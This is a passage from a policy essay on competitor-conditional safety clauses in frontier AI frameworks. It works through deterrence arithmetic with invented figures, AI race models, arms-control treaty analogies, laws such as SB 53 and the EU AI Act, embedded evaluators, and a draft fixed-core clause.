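where *p* is the chance it sees of the developer responding and *L* is what it would lose from the response. The product *p* × *L* is the clause's deterrent force.

Each safeguard that the developer could relax contributes something to *L*, and relaxing it also does some harm to the world. These figures are invented:

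| Safeguard the developer relaxes | Rival's loss | Harm to the world |
|---|---|---|
| Model weight security | 2 | 9 |
| Misuse safeguards | 3 | 8 |
| Internal-use controls | 5 | 7 |
| Testing time | 6 | 2 |
| Borderline refusals | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 27 |

If everything is conditional, the developer can threaten the rival with a loss of 20. If the first three safeguards are in the fixed core, it can threaten a loss of only 10. The harm from carrying out the threat falls much further, from 27 to 3.

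Halving the threat doesn't necessarily halve its deterrent force, because the rival may find the smaller threat easier to believe. Suppose the rival would lose 20 if the developer relaxed everything, and 10 if it relaxed only testing time and borderline refusals. If the rival thinks the developer is 30% likely to carry out the full threat and 80% likely to carry out the partial one, its expected loss is 0.3 × 20 = 6 under the full threat and 0.8 × 10 = 8 under the partial one. Only the partial threat would then deter a rival that would gain 7 by cutting its safeguards.

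The full threat deters more if the rival sees more than a 40% chance of full relaxation, since 0.4 × 20 is also 8. With these figures, the partial threat deters more only if the rival thinks it is more than twice as likely to be carried out as the full one.

### Why the smaller threat may be more believable

In *The Art of Commitment*, the economist Thomas Schelling studied this problem in military strategy. He writes that some threats are persuasive by themselves, while others "are bound to look like bluffs". A threat is hard to make believable when it commits a country to something it might prefer not to do when the time comes.

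A developer that relaxed every safeguard to punish a rival would expose its own weights to theft and lose much of its ability to see what its models were doing. The rival can see that the developer would regret this, so it has reason to doubt the threat. A threat to shorten the tests is more believable, because a company in a close race is already tempted to do that.

A threat is also less credible when the provocation is small. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, a 2025 article on nuclear deterrence, points out that no state would intentionally launch a strategic nuclear strike on an opponent able to strike back unless its own existence was at stake. Nuclear weapons therefore fail to deter many lesser provocations. Similarly, few rivals would believe that a developer would abandon its weight security because another developer had cut two weeks of testing.

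*Randomization of Threats and Promises* (Schelling, 1959) considers how a country with only one enormous threat can use chance to divide it into smaller ones. A country that wouldn't credibly start a war over a small matter might credibly accept a small risk of one. An AI developer doesn't need to use chance, because its safeguards are already separate and it can threaten to relax a few whose loss would be less dangerous.

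A country can also make its own response harder to avoid. The lecture *Credible Commitments* gives the example of American troops stationed in Europe during the Cold War. A Soviet invasion would have had to kill them, and the United States would then have been forced to fight even if it cared little about Europe. OpenAI's clause instead makes a response harder to carry out, because OpenAI has to satisfy several conditions before it may respond. Those conditions make the clause safer but weaken it as a threat.

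The military comparison is limited because states spend decades signalling their intentions to each other, while no frontier developer seems to have openly used one of these clauses. Rivals therefore have almost nothing to base an estimate of *p* on. Some might put the chance of full relaxation well above 40%, reasoning that companies under commercial pressure usually give way. Anthropic's rewriting of its policy in February 2026 would somewhat support that view.

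Both threats also depend on the developer noticing the rival's cut. If the 30% and 80% chances of a response apply only once the developer knows, and it has a one-in-four chance of finding out, the deterrent forces fall from 6 and 8 to 1.5 and 2, and neither threat would deter much. Low odds of detection are normal for internal-use controls, which outsiders can rarely see.

### What happens when the threat fails

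A drafter shouldn't simply choose whichever threat deters more, because the developer may have to carry it out. The model can include this if we also assume that the rival's own cut does 10 points of harm, that its gain from cutting is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20, and that its beliefs about the developer are accurate.

Under the partial threat, the rival cuts if its gain is above 8, which happens 60% of the time. Each cut does 10 points of harm, with an 80% chance of another 3 from the response, for an expected 12.4 points per cut. The overall expected harm is 0.6 × 12.4 ≈ 7.4.

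| What the developer may relax | Chance of a response | Chance that the rival cuts | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 100% | 10.0 |
| Testing time and borderline refusals | 80% | 60% | 7.4 |
| Everything | 30% | 70% | 12.7 |
| Everything | 60% | 40% | 10.5 |
| Everything | 80% | 20% | 6.3 |

At 60%, the full threat deters the rival more often than the partial threat does, but its expected harm is higher because the developer often gives up its most important safeguards when deterrence fails. The full threat does less harm than the partial one only if the chance of a response is above about 76%. Below about 63%, it does more harm than having no conditional clause.

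The case for threatening everything is stronger when the rival's own cut would be very dangerous. If that cut did 50 points of harm instead of 10, preventing it would matter much more than limiting the response, and the full threat would become better than the partial one at about 51%. But a developer that believed this would have to be confident that its rival took the threat seriously, and the most dangerous cuts are often those outsiders are least likely to see.

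### Which safeguards carry the threat

A drafter can find out how much each safeguard contributes by moving them into the core one at a time:

| Fixed so far | Threat remaining | Harm if carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 27 |
| Weight security | 18 | 18 |
| Weight security and misuse safeguards | 15 | 10 |
| Weight security, misuse safeguards and internal-use controls | 10 | 3 |

Keeping weight security fixed removes a third of the harm but only a tenth of the threat. A rival has little to fear from a developer relaxing its weight security, because the developer regains little by doing so. The same is now true of narrow classifiers for weapons questions.

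Internal-use controls are the hard case because they slow research. Relaxing them would help the developer catch up, so keeping them fixed reduces the threat by 5 points. If the rival's belief stayed at 80%, leaving these controls out of the core would raise the deterrent force from 8 to 12.

Under the assumptions above, expected harm would then be 7.2, slightly lower than the 7.4 with the controls fixed. But the advantage disappears if the chance of a response falls below about 77%. It would probably fall further than that, because a developer that stopped monitoring its own models would be putting its own business at serious risk, and the rival would know it. On these figures, the choice depends almost entirely on how believable the threat is.

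A drafter who can't estimate how a fixed core affects deterrence has other reasons to fix the controls. Most importantly, a rival's carelessness doesn't make them less necessary. If only the longer part of a waiting period is conditional, the developer can still threaten to speed up its research.

The table probably overstates how much of the threat a core removes, because it leaves out promises to pause and a demanding standard of argument before proceeding, the two commitments that could delay a developer the most. If both stay conditional, a developer with a broad core could still speed up a lot by relaxing them.

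### What a floor does over several rounds

The model so far stops after one cut and one response. In practice the rival can cut again.

In this example, both companies start at 80 on the 0-to-100 score for resistance to jailbreaks. The rival believes it wins customers by being 10 points less strict than the developer, so each round it moves to 10 points below the developer's last score. The developer then drops to the lowest score its clause allows. With only a relative floor, that is one point above the rival. If the clause also has an absolute floor of 60, the lowest allowed score is either 60 or one point above the rival, whichever is higher.

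| Round | Rival, relative floor only | Developer, relative floor only | Rival, both floors | Developer, both floors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 71 | 70 | 71 |
| 2 | 61 | 62 | 61 | 62 |
| 3 | 52 | 53 | 52 | 60 |
| 4 | 43 | 44 | 50 | 60 |
| 5 | 34 | 35 | 50 | 60 |

With only the relative floor, the developer loses 9 points a round and is always the more careful company. The absolute floor stops the developer's fall at 60. In this example it also stops the rival at 50, because the rival already has the gap it wanted. A rival with another reason to cut further would keep cutting, but the developer wouldn't follow.

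Adding more companies makes the relative floor look worse. If four developers each promise only to be more protective than the least careful competitor, a reckless fifth can leave all five with weak safeguards.

A relative floor works much better if everyone has one. Suppose one company scores 80 on safety, its competitor scores 70, and both have promised to stay above any rival whose weakness they rely on. The first company may fall to 71, but the second isn't allowed to fall at all, because its competitor is still stricter. The decline therefore happens only if at least one company cuts its safeguards without having made such a promise. OpenAI adopted its floor "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety", and the floor would probably prevent one among companies that had all adopted it, but the companies most likely to start a race are not the ones that would adopt it.

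*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a similar ratchet, in which each team keeps reducing its precautions slightly until no team gains by reducing them further, which may happen well before anyone reaches zero. In the model, teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

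If nobody knows anyone's capability, each of *n* teams chooses

*s* = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*)

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. Here *e* is enmity, which measures how much a team minds another team's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster). With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams settle at a safety level of 0.5 and five teams at 0.2. The chance of disaster is therefore 50% with two teams and 80% with five. An absolute floor of 0.4 would make no difference to the two teams, but it would halve the five teams' failure to take precautions only if it were higher still, at 0.6, where the chance of disaster is 40%. How much a floor achieves thus depends on where the race would have stopped without it.

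Some experimental evidence also suggests that people respond to recklessness by being reckless themselves. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), paired participants repeatedly chose between Safe and Unsafe development. A Safe choice moved a player forward 1 step. An Unsafe choice moved them forward 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff, but each one raised their own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

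Participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In the fullest statistical model, which used 2,888 decisions by 338 people, this multiplied the odds by about 1.8. Falling behind also made Unsafe choices more common. Raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60% to 90% made no significant difference, and neither did participants' general willingness to take risks.

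These results fit the downward spiral in the table, but they call for some caution. The researchers turned to an exploratory analysis of how players reacted to each other after the data failed to support their preregistered hypotheses. The players also bore their own risks, whereas most victims of an AI catastrophe would be outside the company that caused it.

Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated competing strategies. The one closest to a competitor-conditional clause starts Safe and then responds to the opponent's previous move. When the simulation strongly favoured more successful strategies, this one became dominant only where the maximum setback risk was 90%. At 60%, a strategy that started Unsafe and then responded did best, and at 10%, always choosing Unsafe did. Conditional restraint seems to do well when recklessness endangers the reckless company itself, which is hard to arrange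 with a clause.

### Whether a rival can exploit a known floor

A rival can use a public floor to work out what it can do without provoking a response. Suppose it would gain 9 points by cutting its own safeguards. It can calculate that the partial threat has a force of only 8, and go ahead. If the developer had left everything conditional and the rival saw a 50% chance of full relaxation, the force would have been 10 and the rival would have held back. A drafter who publishes a generous core should expect some failures of deterrence like this.

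A developer's fixed safeguard seems to weaken deterrence most when a rival cuts the same safeguard. A rival that stops monitoring its internal models knows that the developer can't respond by doing the same. But the developer could respond in another way, such as by shortening its testing.

Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, studied this kind of linking among companies that face each other in several markets and want to avoid competing too hard. In some circumstances, if the threat of retaliation in one market is stronger than cooperation there requires, companies can use the excess to support cooperation in another market where the threat is too weak.

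Suppose a rival would gain 5 points by cutting its internal controls and 2 by cutting its testing time. If the developer may reply only in kind, nothing deters the rival from cutting internal controls, while the threat on testing time is worth 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, more than twice what is needed to deter that cut. If either cut could lead the developer to relax both testing time and borderline refusals, the rival would expect to lose 8. The response would be the same after one cut or two, so the rival would have no reason to stop at one. The expected loss of 8 therefore has to exceed the rival's total gain of 7 from both cuts, which it narrowly does.

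If the threat fell equally short for every safeguard, linking them wouldn't create deterrence, because it would only add up the shortfalls. But *Multimarket Contact, Concavity and Collusion* finds that linking always helps when a company's objective is strictly concave, meaning that each further loss hurts it more than the last. Linking can then sustain cooperation in every market, even where no market could have sustained it alone. A developer that depends on nervous investors might have such an objective, since it could survive losing one group of customers but not several at once.

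Both papers are about companies that compete repeatedly and whose cooperation raises prices, which harms customers. The same mechanism applies to safeguards if rivals expect to keep competing and can see each other's cuts.

Existing clauses make little use of it, and OpenAI's restriction to one capability area rules much of it out. There is good reason for such a limit, because a rival's weak monitoring doesn't make the developer's testing redundant. Shortening the tests in response therefore adds risk, which counts against the change under the redundancy test. A drafter who links the two is imposing a penalty and has to justify the extra risk by its deterrent effect.

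A core that a developer can rewrite may be harder to exploit than it looks. If the rival sees a 10% chance that the developer would abandon its core as well, the rival expects to lose another 0.1 × 10 = 1 point, which raises the deterrent force to 9. Nobody should write a clause to create this doubt, because it also makes the core less reliable for everyone else.

The exploitation argument also assumes that a rival with a more cautious competitor will become more reckless. It may do the opposite, because a company that is already ahead has less need to take risks. Armstrong and colleagues' model has no fixed commitments, but it is easy to add one. Take the two-team case in which both choose 0.5, and let one team credibly fix its safety at 0.7 beforehand. The other team's best choice is now the *s* that maximises its chance of winning with a successful AI:

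*s* × [1 − (0.3 + *s*)² ÷ 2]

The maximum is at about 0.62. The uncommitted team becomes safer too, because it is now likely to win even if it cuts fewer precautions. The chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 34%. The committed team wins 43% of the time instead of 50%, but its chance of building a successful AI rises from 25% to 30%.

This result is encouraging for a fixed core because it doesn't depend on any threat. But it comes from a model in which the race happens once and the winner gains nothing more from speed. A real company might use its lead to raise more money and go even faster.

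The experiment gives mixed support. Being further ahead made participants less likely to choose Unsafe when both players had just chosen Safe, though the effect was only just statistically significant. Participants who had just chosen Unsafe didn't become more careful when they were ahead. A rival that gained its lead by cutting safeguards may therefore keep cutting them, while one that was careful may feel less pressure to start.

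### When companies can watch and answer each other

Recent models let companies respond to their rivals' actions over time, which is closer to what a competitor-conditional clause assumes. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each develop AI at any speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety advances separately at a constant speed *g*, which is slower than racing. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits.

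Each firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate *α* and shrinks with its rival's at rate *β*. The outcome depends on how the disaster rate compares with two cutoffs, (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, these are 0.5 and 1:

| Effective disaster rate | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing; they cannot keep to a safe pace permanently |
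| Between 0.5 and 1 | Either racing or keeping pace with safety |
| Above 1 | Keeping pace with safety; always racing no longer makes sense for a firm that can respond to events |

In the middle range, the threat of racing can keep both firms at a safe pace. At a disaster rate of 0.9, two level firms each get 0.400 per unit of initial profit if both keep to the safe pace, and 0.345 if both race. A firm with a small lead would lose by slowing down alone against a rival that always raced, getting 0.340 instead of 0.345. But both firms can keep to the safe pace if each will race forever once the other departs from it.

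That threat is credible because racing is also each firm's best choice once the other has started. Shorter testing is a more believable response than weaker weight security for the same reason. Below the lower cutoff, however, no threat works, because each firm sees so little danger that it would rather race than have both hold back.

Above the upper cutoff, the firms may not need a threat. Fudenberg and Koh show that both can then keep pace with safety whatever the other has done, because racing is too dangerous even against an opponent that will never retaliate. If frontier developers believed the risks were that high, they would lose nothing by making a fixed core unconditional.

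The model doesn't include separate safeguards. Firms choose only their overall speed, and safety improves at the same rate whatever they do, so neither can weaken its weight security or set a floor. The results apply best to pauses, testing time and the pace of research. They are little help in deciding whether to leave misuse screening conditional.

Slow detection weakens the threat. If firms can hide a new model until they deploy it, one of them can race in secret and build a lasting lead before the other responds. With the same figures and a constant disaster rate of 0.9, cheating becomes profitable if the firm can stay hidden long enough to raise its profits about 84% above what it would have earned at a safe pace. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators such as METR, working inside the companies, could speed up detection.

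Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous. In their two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the teams know each other's capabilities. Teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level only once, so the leader uses the information to work out how many precautions it has to give up to stay ahead. The newer model reaches a different result because teams can use the information to respond to a rival that stops cooperating. A clause needs conditions like those in the newer model, where outsiders learn about weakened safeguards soon enough for a response to matter.

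Even then, information can encourage firms to wait. In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can permanently stop developing, with a delay before the rival finds out. When the danger is high, each firm prefers to stop if its rival does, but would rather stop second. Faster detection reduces what a firm loses by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so a moderate improvement in transparency can eliminate an equilibrium in which both stop early, though a large enough improvement restores it.

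Anthropic's upward clause could create a similar wait. If every company adopted its wording, each could hold back its extra safeguards until all the others had demonstrated theirs. Real companies can reverse their decisions, so the first to move has less to lose than in the model, but one of them still has to move first. A developer with a fixed core keeps those safeguards without waiting for proof, which gives the others something to observe.

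## Drafting the fixed core so that it holds

Rivals and the public can rely on a fixed core only if the developer can't easily reinterpret or rewrite it. Anthropic and OpenAI each control the text of their own frameworks, so the main way for either company to escape a clause that forbids relaxing a safeguard is to amend it. Clear wording still helps, because it forces a company that wants to weaken a safeguard to amend the text openly.

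### Wording the minimum

| Drafting choice | How it can fail | How the failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| Naming specific measures | The measures stay in place after attackers have learned to get round them | Outside testers succeed more often while the developer reports full compliance |
| Requiring an outcome | The developer judges for itself whether it has achieved the outcome | The tests, or the definition of success, change shortly before a release |
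| Absolute floor | The level becomes outdated as attackers improve | The developer passes its old tests but fails newer ones |
| Relative floor | The level falls with the rival's | The developer's own results get worse each year while the comparison stays favourable |
| "Maintain or improve" | The developer trades a loss in one protection for a gain in another | Specific measures disappear from its reports, which still describe the whole as equally robust |

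Anthropic has experience with both named measures and required outcomes. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that the company's work on ASL-3 security came to focus on a handful of measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave its systems. He considers those limits a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected the many small, "unsexy" improvements that protect against many kinds of attack.

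The misuse safeguards had a clearer goal, which was to make the model hard to jailbreak for certain dangerous uses. Many departments had to work on this, and the outside companies that host Anthropic's models had to run the same classifiers. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic's models would not have become so resistant to jailbreaks without the policy, though he is unsure that the result justified all the effort.

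His account favours stating an outcome and naming only the measures outsiders need to check it, such as access logs. The outcome should also apply on every platform that offers the model. Otherwise a developer could keep strong classifiers on its own website and let a cloud partner run weaker ones.

"Maintain or improve" can set the minimum at the developer's level when the clause takes effect, or raise it with every improvement. Suppose a developer scores 70 for resistance to jailbreaks on the starting date. It tries stricter classifiers that score 85, finds that they block too many biologists, and settles at 78. The developer has kept its promise under the first reading but broken it under the second, and the second will make it hesitate to try anything stricter next time. A clause can avoid this problem by setting the minimum as of a stated date and scheduling reviews of it.

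### Amendment as the main escape

Anthropic broadened its exception for reckless competitors when it revised its policy. According to GovAI, the first version, from September 2023, let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The example was a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe, when AI itself would help with defence. The second version replaced this with a much broader exception for competitors without equivalent safeguards.

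In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its underlying commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It doesn't seem to have invoked the exception in either earlier version of the policy. A rival that relied on the exception to predict Anthropic's behaviour would have missed this change.

Karnofsky, speaking for himself and not Anthropic, defends the change by first noting that the company could always revise its policy. He argues that a rigid commitment helps prevent bad decisions later if its drafters predicted the future well, but otherwise makes it harder to do the right thing. Staff may also try to follow the letter of a rule they find unreasonable while ignoring its purpose. He thinks the policy worked mainly because missing a public goal is embarrassing, even if the goal can be changed.

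Anthropic's main alternative was to reinterpret the promise. In its February announcement, Anthropic says it could have defined the next two levels of safeguards in a way that made compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's spirit. GovAI at first reacted rather negatively to the new version, but came to agree that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments the company won't follow.

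Critics stress that people had relied on the promise. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion says that in almost every conversation on the subject, Anthropic employees described the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Karnofsky concedes that it was easy to get this impression and that Anthropic is responsible for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, wrote in a comment quoted in the discussion of Zvi's post that he would have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. A reader there fairly asked where he had called it empty in advance.

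The timing gives the critics a stronger argument. Anthropic restructured the policy "before we reach these higher levels", when its leaders thought those levels might be less than two years away. That was more honest than waiting until the promise applied and then breaking it. But Anthropic still dropped the promise just as it was about to become hard to keep, and competitors can expect the same of other promises that are hard to keep. GovAI worries that some of the 11 other companies with similar frameworks will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

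Karnofsky's argument is strongest against promises about safeguards that nobody has built yet. It is much weaker against a small core of safeguards already in use, because the developer knows what they cost and whether they work. Anthropic had been running its ASL-3 protections for nine months when it rewrote its policy, and it kept them. A drafter should therefore make only the tested safeguards hard to amend.

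OpenAI's experience shows why a ban on amendments would be a mistake. According to Constantin, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, most of which dated from December 2023, and said the document no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI needed stricter rules, and a clause that prevented all changes would have delayed them.

In the announcement, OpenAI also declared the old framework out of date without publishing a replacement. A company could use such a gap to treat the old minimum as obsolete. A sentence stating that the old text applies until the new one takes effect would prevent this.

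### Who may weaken the core

| Who approves a weakening | How this can fail | How the failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| The company's executives | They face the commercial pressure directly | Amendments follow rivals' releases or come just before the company's own |
| The board | It depends on the executives for information and shares their commercial interest | It approves every proposal and publishes no objections |
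| An independent trust | The company only has to consult it, or can change its powers | The trust's powers or membership change shortly before the policy does |
| A public authority | It acts slowly, or its priorities change after an election | Requests wait for months, or a new official waives the terms |

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the board to approve changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Board approval makes it harder for an executive to change the policy alone, but not for a leadership that agrees on the change. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, proposed amendments go through the standard decision-making process, so rewriting a safeguard needs no more approval than an ordinary decision.

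A better rule lets the developer strengthen the core immediately but requires the consent of the board and an independent body, published reasons and a long wait before weakening it. Six months is a sensible wait because it is probably longer than the usual lead of one American frontier company over another. A developer that weakened its core to catch up with a rival would therefore probably get the benefit only after that contest had ended.

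The difficult cases are replacements, in which a developer removes one measure and adds another that it calls better. The developer shouldn't decide alone whether this counts as a weakening. An outside evaluator could check whether the new measure protects at least as well, and the slower procedure could apply if the evaluator can't confirm that it does. This would let a developer quickly replace a monitoring tool that turns out to have a security flaw.

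Even this rule can't stop a company from ignoring or abolishing its own policy, but it makes the change slow and visible, so employees, customers and governments have time to object before the safeguard is gone.

### What happened when treaties dropped the right to retaliate

States had to choose between conditional and unconditional restraint when they outlawed chemical and biological weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibits the use of both in war. Many states, including France, Britain and the Soviet Union, joined with a reservation that the Protocol would stop binding them towards an enemy if its forces or its allies' forces violated it. These reservations made the Protocol close to a promise not to use the weapons first, backed by a threat to retaliate in kind.

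That threat protected only countries that could carry it out. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, although both countries had joined the Protocol, and Ethiopia had no chemical weapons to respond with. In the Second World War, Britain and Germany had large stocks of chemical weapons but did not use them against each other on the battlefield, partly because each feared retaliation.

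The later treaties removed the condition. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 promise "never in any circumstances" to develop or keep biological weapons, and members of the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 promise "never under any circumstances" to develop, keep or use chemical weapons.

General treaty law contains a similar principle. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a serious breach by one party can entitle the others to suspend a treaty. Paragraph 5 makes an exception for provisions that protect people in humanitarian treaties, so a state can't stop protecting its prisoners because its enemy mistreats prisoners. Doing so would harm different people from those the enemy mistreated. Similarly, a developer that stops monitoring its own models endangers people whom its rival's models might never have harmed.

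The Chemical Weapons Convention replaced retaliation in kind with inspections and collective penalties. International inspectors visit members' facilities, and a member can request a short-notice inspection of another. Members can suspend a violator's rights and refer serious cases to the United Nations. They also help a member under chemical attack, for instance with protective equipment, which reduces what the attacker gains. Members kept their conventional forces, and some kept nuclear weapons, so they still had other ways to deter an attack.

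These arrangements didn't prevent every violation. Syria used chemical weapons after joining the convention in 2013. The other members suspended some of its rights in 2021 but didn't resume making the weapons themselves, and the United States finished destroying its declared stock in 2023. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining. An unconditional ban can therefore survive a violation, but it needs a way to check who is complying.

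The comparison with AI companies has several weaknesses. A state that joins a treaty receives the same promise from the other members, whereas a developer that fixes its safeguards may receive no promise in return. Many military planners also doubted that chemical and biological weapons were very useful, so giving them up was fairly easy. Narrow weapons classifiers are also easy for a developer to keep, but controls that slow its research are harder to keep. A company also has no army to fall back on. It can still shorten its testing in response to a rival. Under the deterrence model, this may be a more believable threat than abandoning all its safeguards, but most penalties would have to come from governments, customers and employees.

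Treaties are much harder to change than company policies. No state can amend the Chemical Weapons Convention alone. A state can withdraw, but only by giving 90 days' notice to the other members and the United Nations Security Council and explaining which extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. A developer can adopt a similar withdrawal rule unilaterally by promising to give long notice and specific reasons before it drops its core safeguards.

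### What the law already fixes

METR expected from the beginning that voluntary commitments would not be enough to contain the risks. Legislators have since added two kinds of duty that are easy to confuse. One requires a developer to follow the framework it has published, and the other sets a minimum that the developer must meet regardless of what its framework contains.

| Measure | Duty to follow one's own framework | Minimum in the measure itself |
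|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Publication and reporting duties, but no required level of safeguards |
| EU AI Act | Not directly | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must reduce systemic risks and have adequate cybersecurity |
| EU code of practice | Yes, for companies that sign | A security goal that covers outside attackers and insiders, among other measures |
| White House accord of September 2026 | No | Four layers of controls and audits, without legal force |

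SB 53 mostly belongs to the first kind. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that the law lets companies design their own risk management and public bodies verify the companies' claims, and that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in 2025 that would have forbidden deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor and legislature later agreed to changes that brought the law close to California's.

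A law of this kind enforces a framework together with its exceptions, so if the framework allows a developer to relax its security when a rival does, the developer can do so and still comply. SB 53 also allows amendments, as long as the developer publishes the new text and its justification within 30 days of a material change. A company could therefore weaken a safeguard soon after a rival did and publish its justification a month later, without breaking its duty to follow its framework.

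The penalty for breaking the framework is at most $1 million per violation, which is probably less than OpenAI spent on computing to investigate the Hugging Face incident. For a large developer, publicity and the Attorney General's attention probably matter more than the fine.

A drafter who wants legal backing for the core should also put it in the document that the law covers. A safeguard that a company promises only in its voluntary policy may fall outside the legal duty to follow the published framework. GovAI notes that Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory obligations, and OpenAI has its governance framework.

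The EU's AI Act comes closer to a legal minimum. Its duties to assess and reduce systemic risks and to protect the model have no exception for a competitor's conduct. The penalties are also much larger, at up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion.

The Act sets general requirements, such as "adequate" cybersecurity, that leave much to interpretation. The code of practice is more detailed. Companies that sign it must name the attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders, which would make it harder to quietly drop a group from the list. But the code still leaves many levels of protection to the developer's judgement, so a fixed core would be useful even in Europe.

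Ordinary liability law may create another minimum. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, brought under a California law on computer access and fraud. If the claim succeeds, OpenAI would be liable for the damage regardless of how its competitors had behaved.

The US federal government also has a framework for reviewing models, but it has kept the rules private. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the framework reportedly includes a 30-day review, during which submitted models would stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs and limits on employees' use. An outside authority would set some of the model's security and internal-use controls for that month. But the framework seems to exclude open-weight models, including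 the Chinese ones that worry Washington most.

### The White House accord and joint commitment

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page safety text. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while Duball calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The signatories and terms match, so both names appear to refer to the same document.

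It describes four layers of protection:

1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, and keep them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

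According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the accord makes every company responsible for developing its own technology safely. The signatories commit to the measures "regardless of whether this is required of companies", so the commitment applies even without a law. The published wording makes no exception if a rival breaks its promise, so on an ordinary reading each company must still keep its own.

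The accord requires these layers to exist but doesn't specify how strong they must be. A company could halve its monitoring and still have internal controls, a team to check them, an auditor and a committee. Apart from a brief reference to technical systems, the published terms set no specific standard for weight security and no required level of resistance to jailbreaks. The companies agreed to meet regularly to update standards, and they could use those meetings to raise the minimum or to lower it together.

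The White House also announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described it as a start. The accord is most useful to a drafter because six leading companies have accepted independent assessment without making it conditional on their rivals. A developer can cite their acceptance when it puts outside evaluation in its own core.

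### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works for an outside organisation but has much the same access to the developer's systems and staff as an employee. Amodei wants the law to require such evaluators, and Anthropic has unilaterally committed to having them. The White House accord calls for an outside auditor or evaluator but doesn't specify employee-like access.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given this access to six METR staff, whom it compared to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential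 information and ask for a delay in publication.

The evaluator of a fixed core has to find out whether the developer kept particular promises, which is a narrower task than judging whether a model is safe. For weight security, it can compare the list of people with access against the recorded approvals and try to copy a harmless file as large as the weights. For misuse safeguards, it can run new jailbreaks and inspect a sample of customer exemptions. For internal-use controls, it can check whether monitoring was on and what staff did about serious alerts.

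Sampling can make this manageable. Suppose a developer leaves monitoring off in 5% of its training runs. An evaluator who checks 20 runs at random has a 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% chance of finding at least one unmonitored run, and one who checks 60 has a 95% chance. These percentages don't apply if the developer chooses the runs, so the evaluator has to draw the sample, using records that the developer can't edit for the check, such as the computing system's own list of jobs.

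Embedded evaluators can fail in less obvious ways. The company controls their access, and evaluators who work beside its staff for months may become reluctant to embarrass them. The agreed scope can also leave out the safeguard that most needs checking. Warning signs would be a narrower scope, repeated publication delays or an evaluator's unexplained departure.

If the evaluator has to report on a fixed date every quarter whether the developer kept each safeguard, outsiders will notice a missing answer. The developer can redact how its security works without hiding whether it met its standard.

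### A model clause

This clause is for a developer that already has the safeguards it names. The drafter sets the bracketed numbers based on test results.

1. "We will keep the safeguards in lines 2 to 5 whatever any other developer does."

   "Will" makes this a commitment instead of a forecast. The line has no trigger, so nobody has to establish what a rival has done.

2. "For every model more capable than the best whose weights are public, we will maintain and test security designed to stop the attackers in RAND's SL3, and employees with access to the weights."

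This wording names the attackers, so the developer can update its methods without quietly dropping a threat. It says "designed to stop" because no security is perfect. Naming employees separately avoids the exclusion Anthropic made in May 2025.

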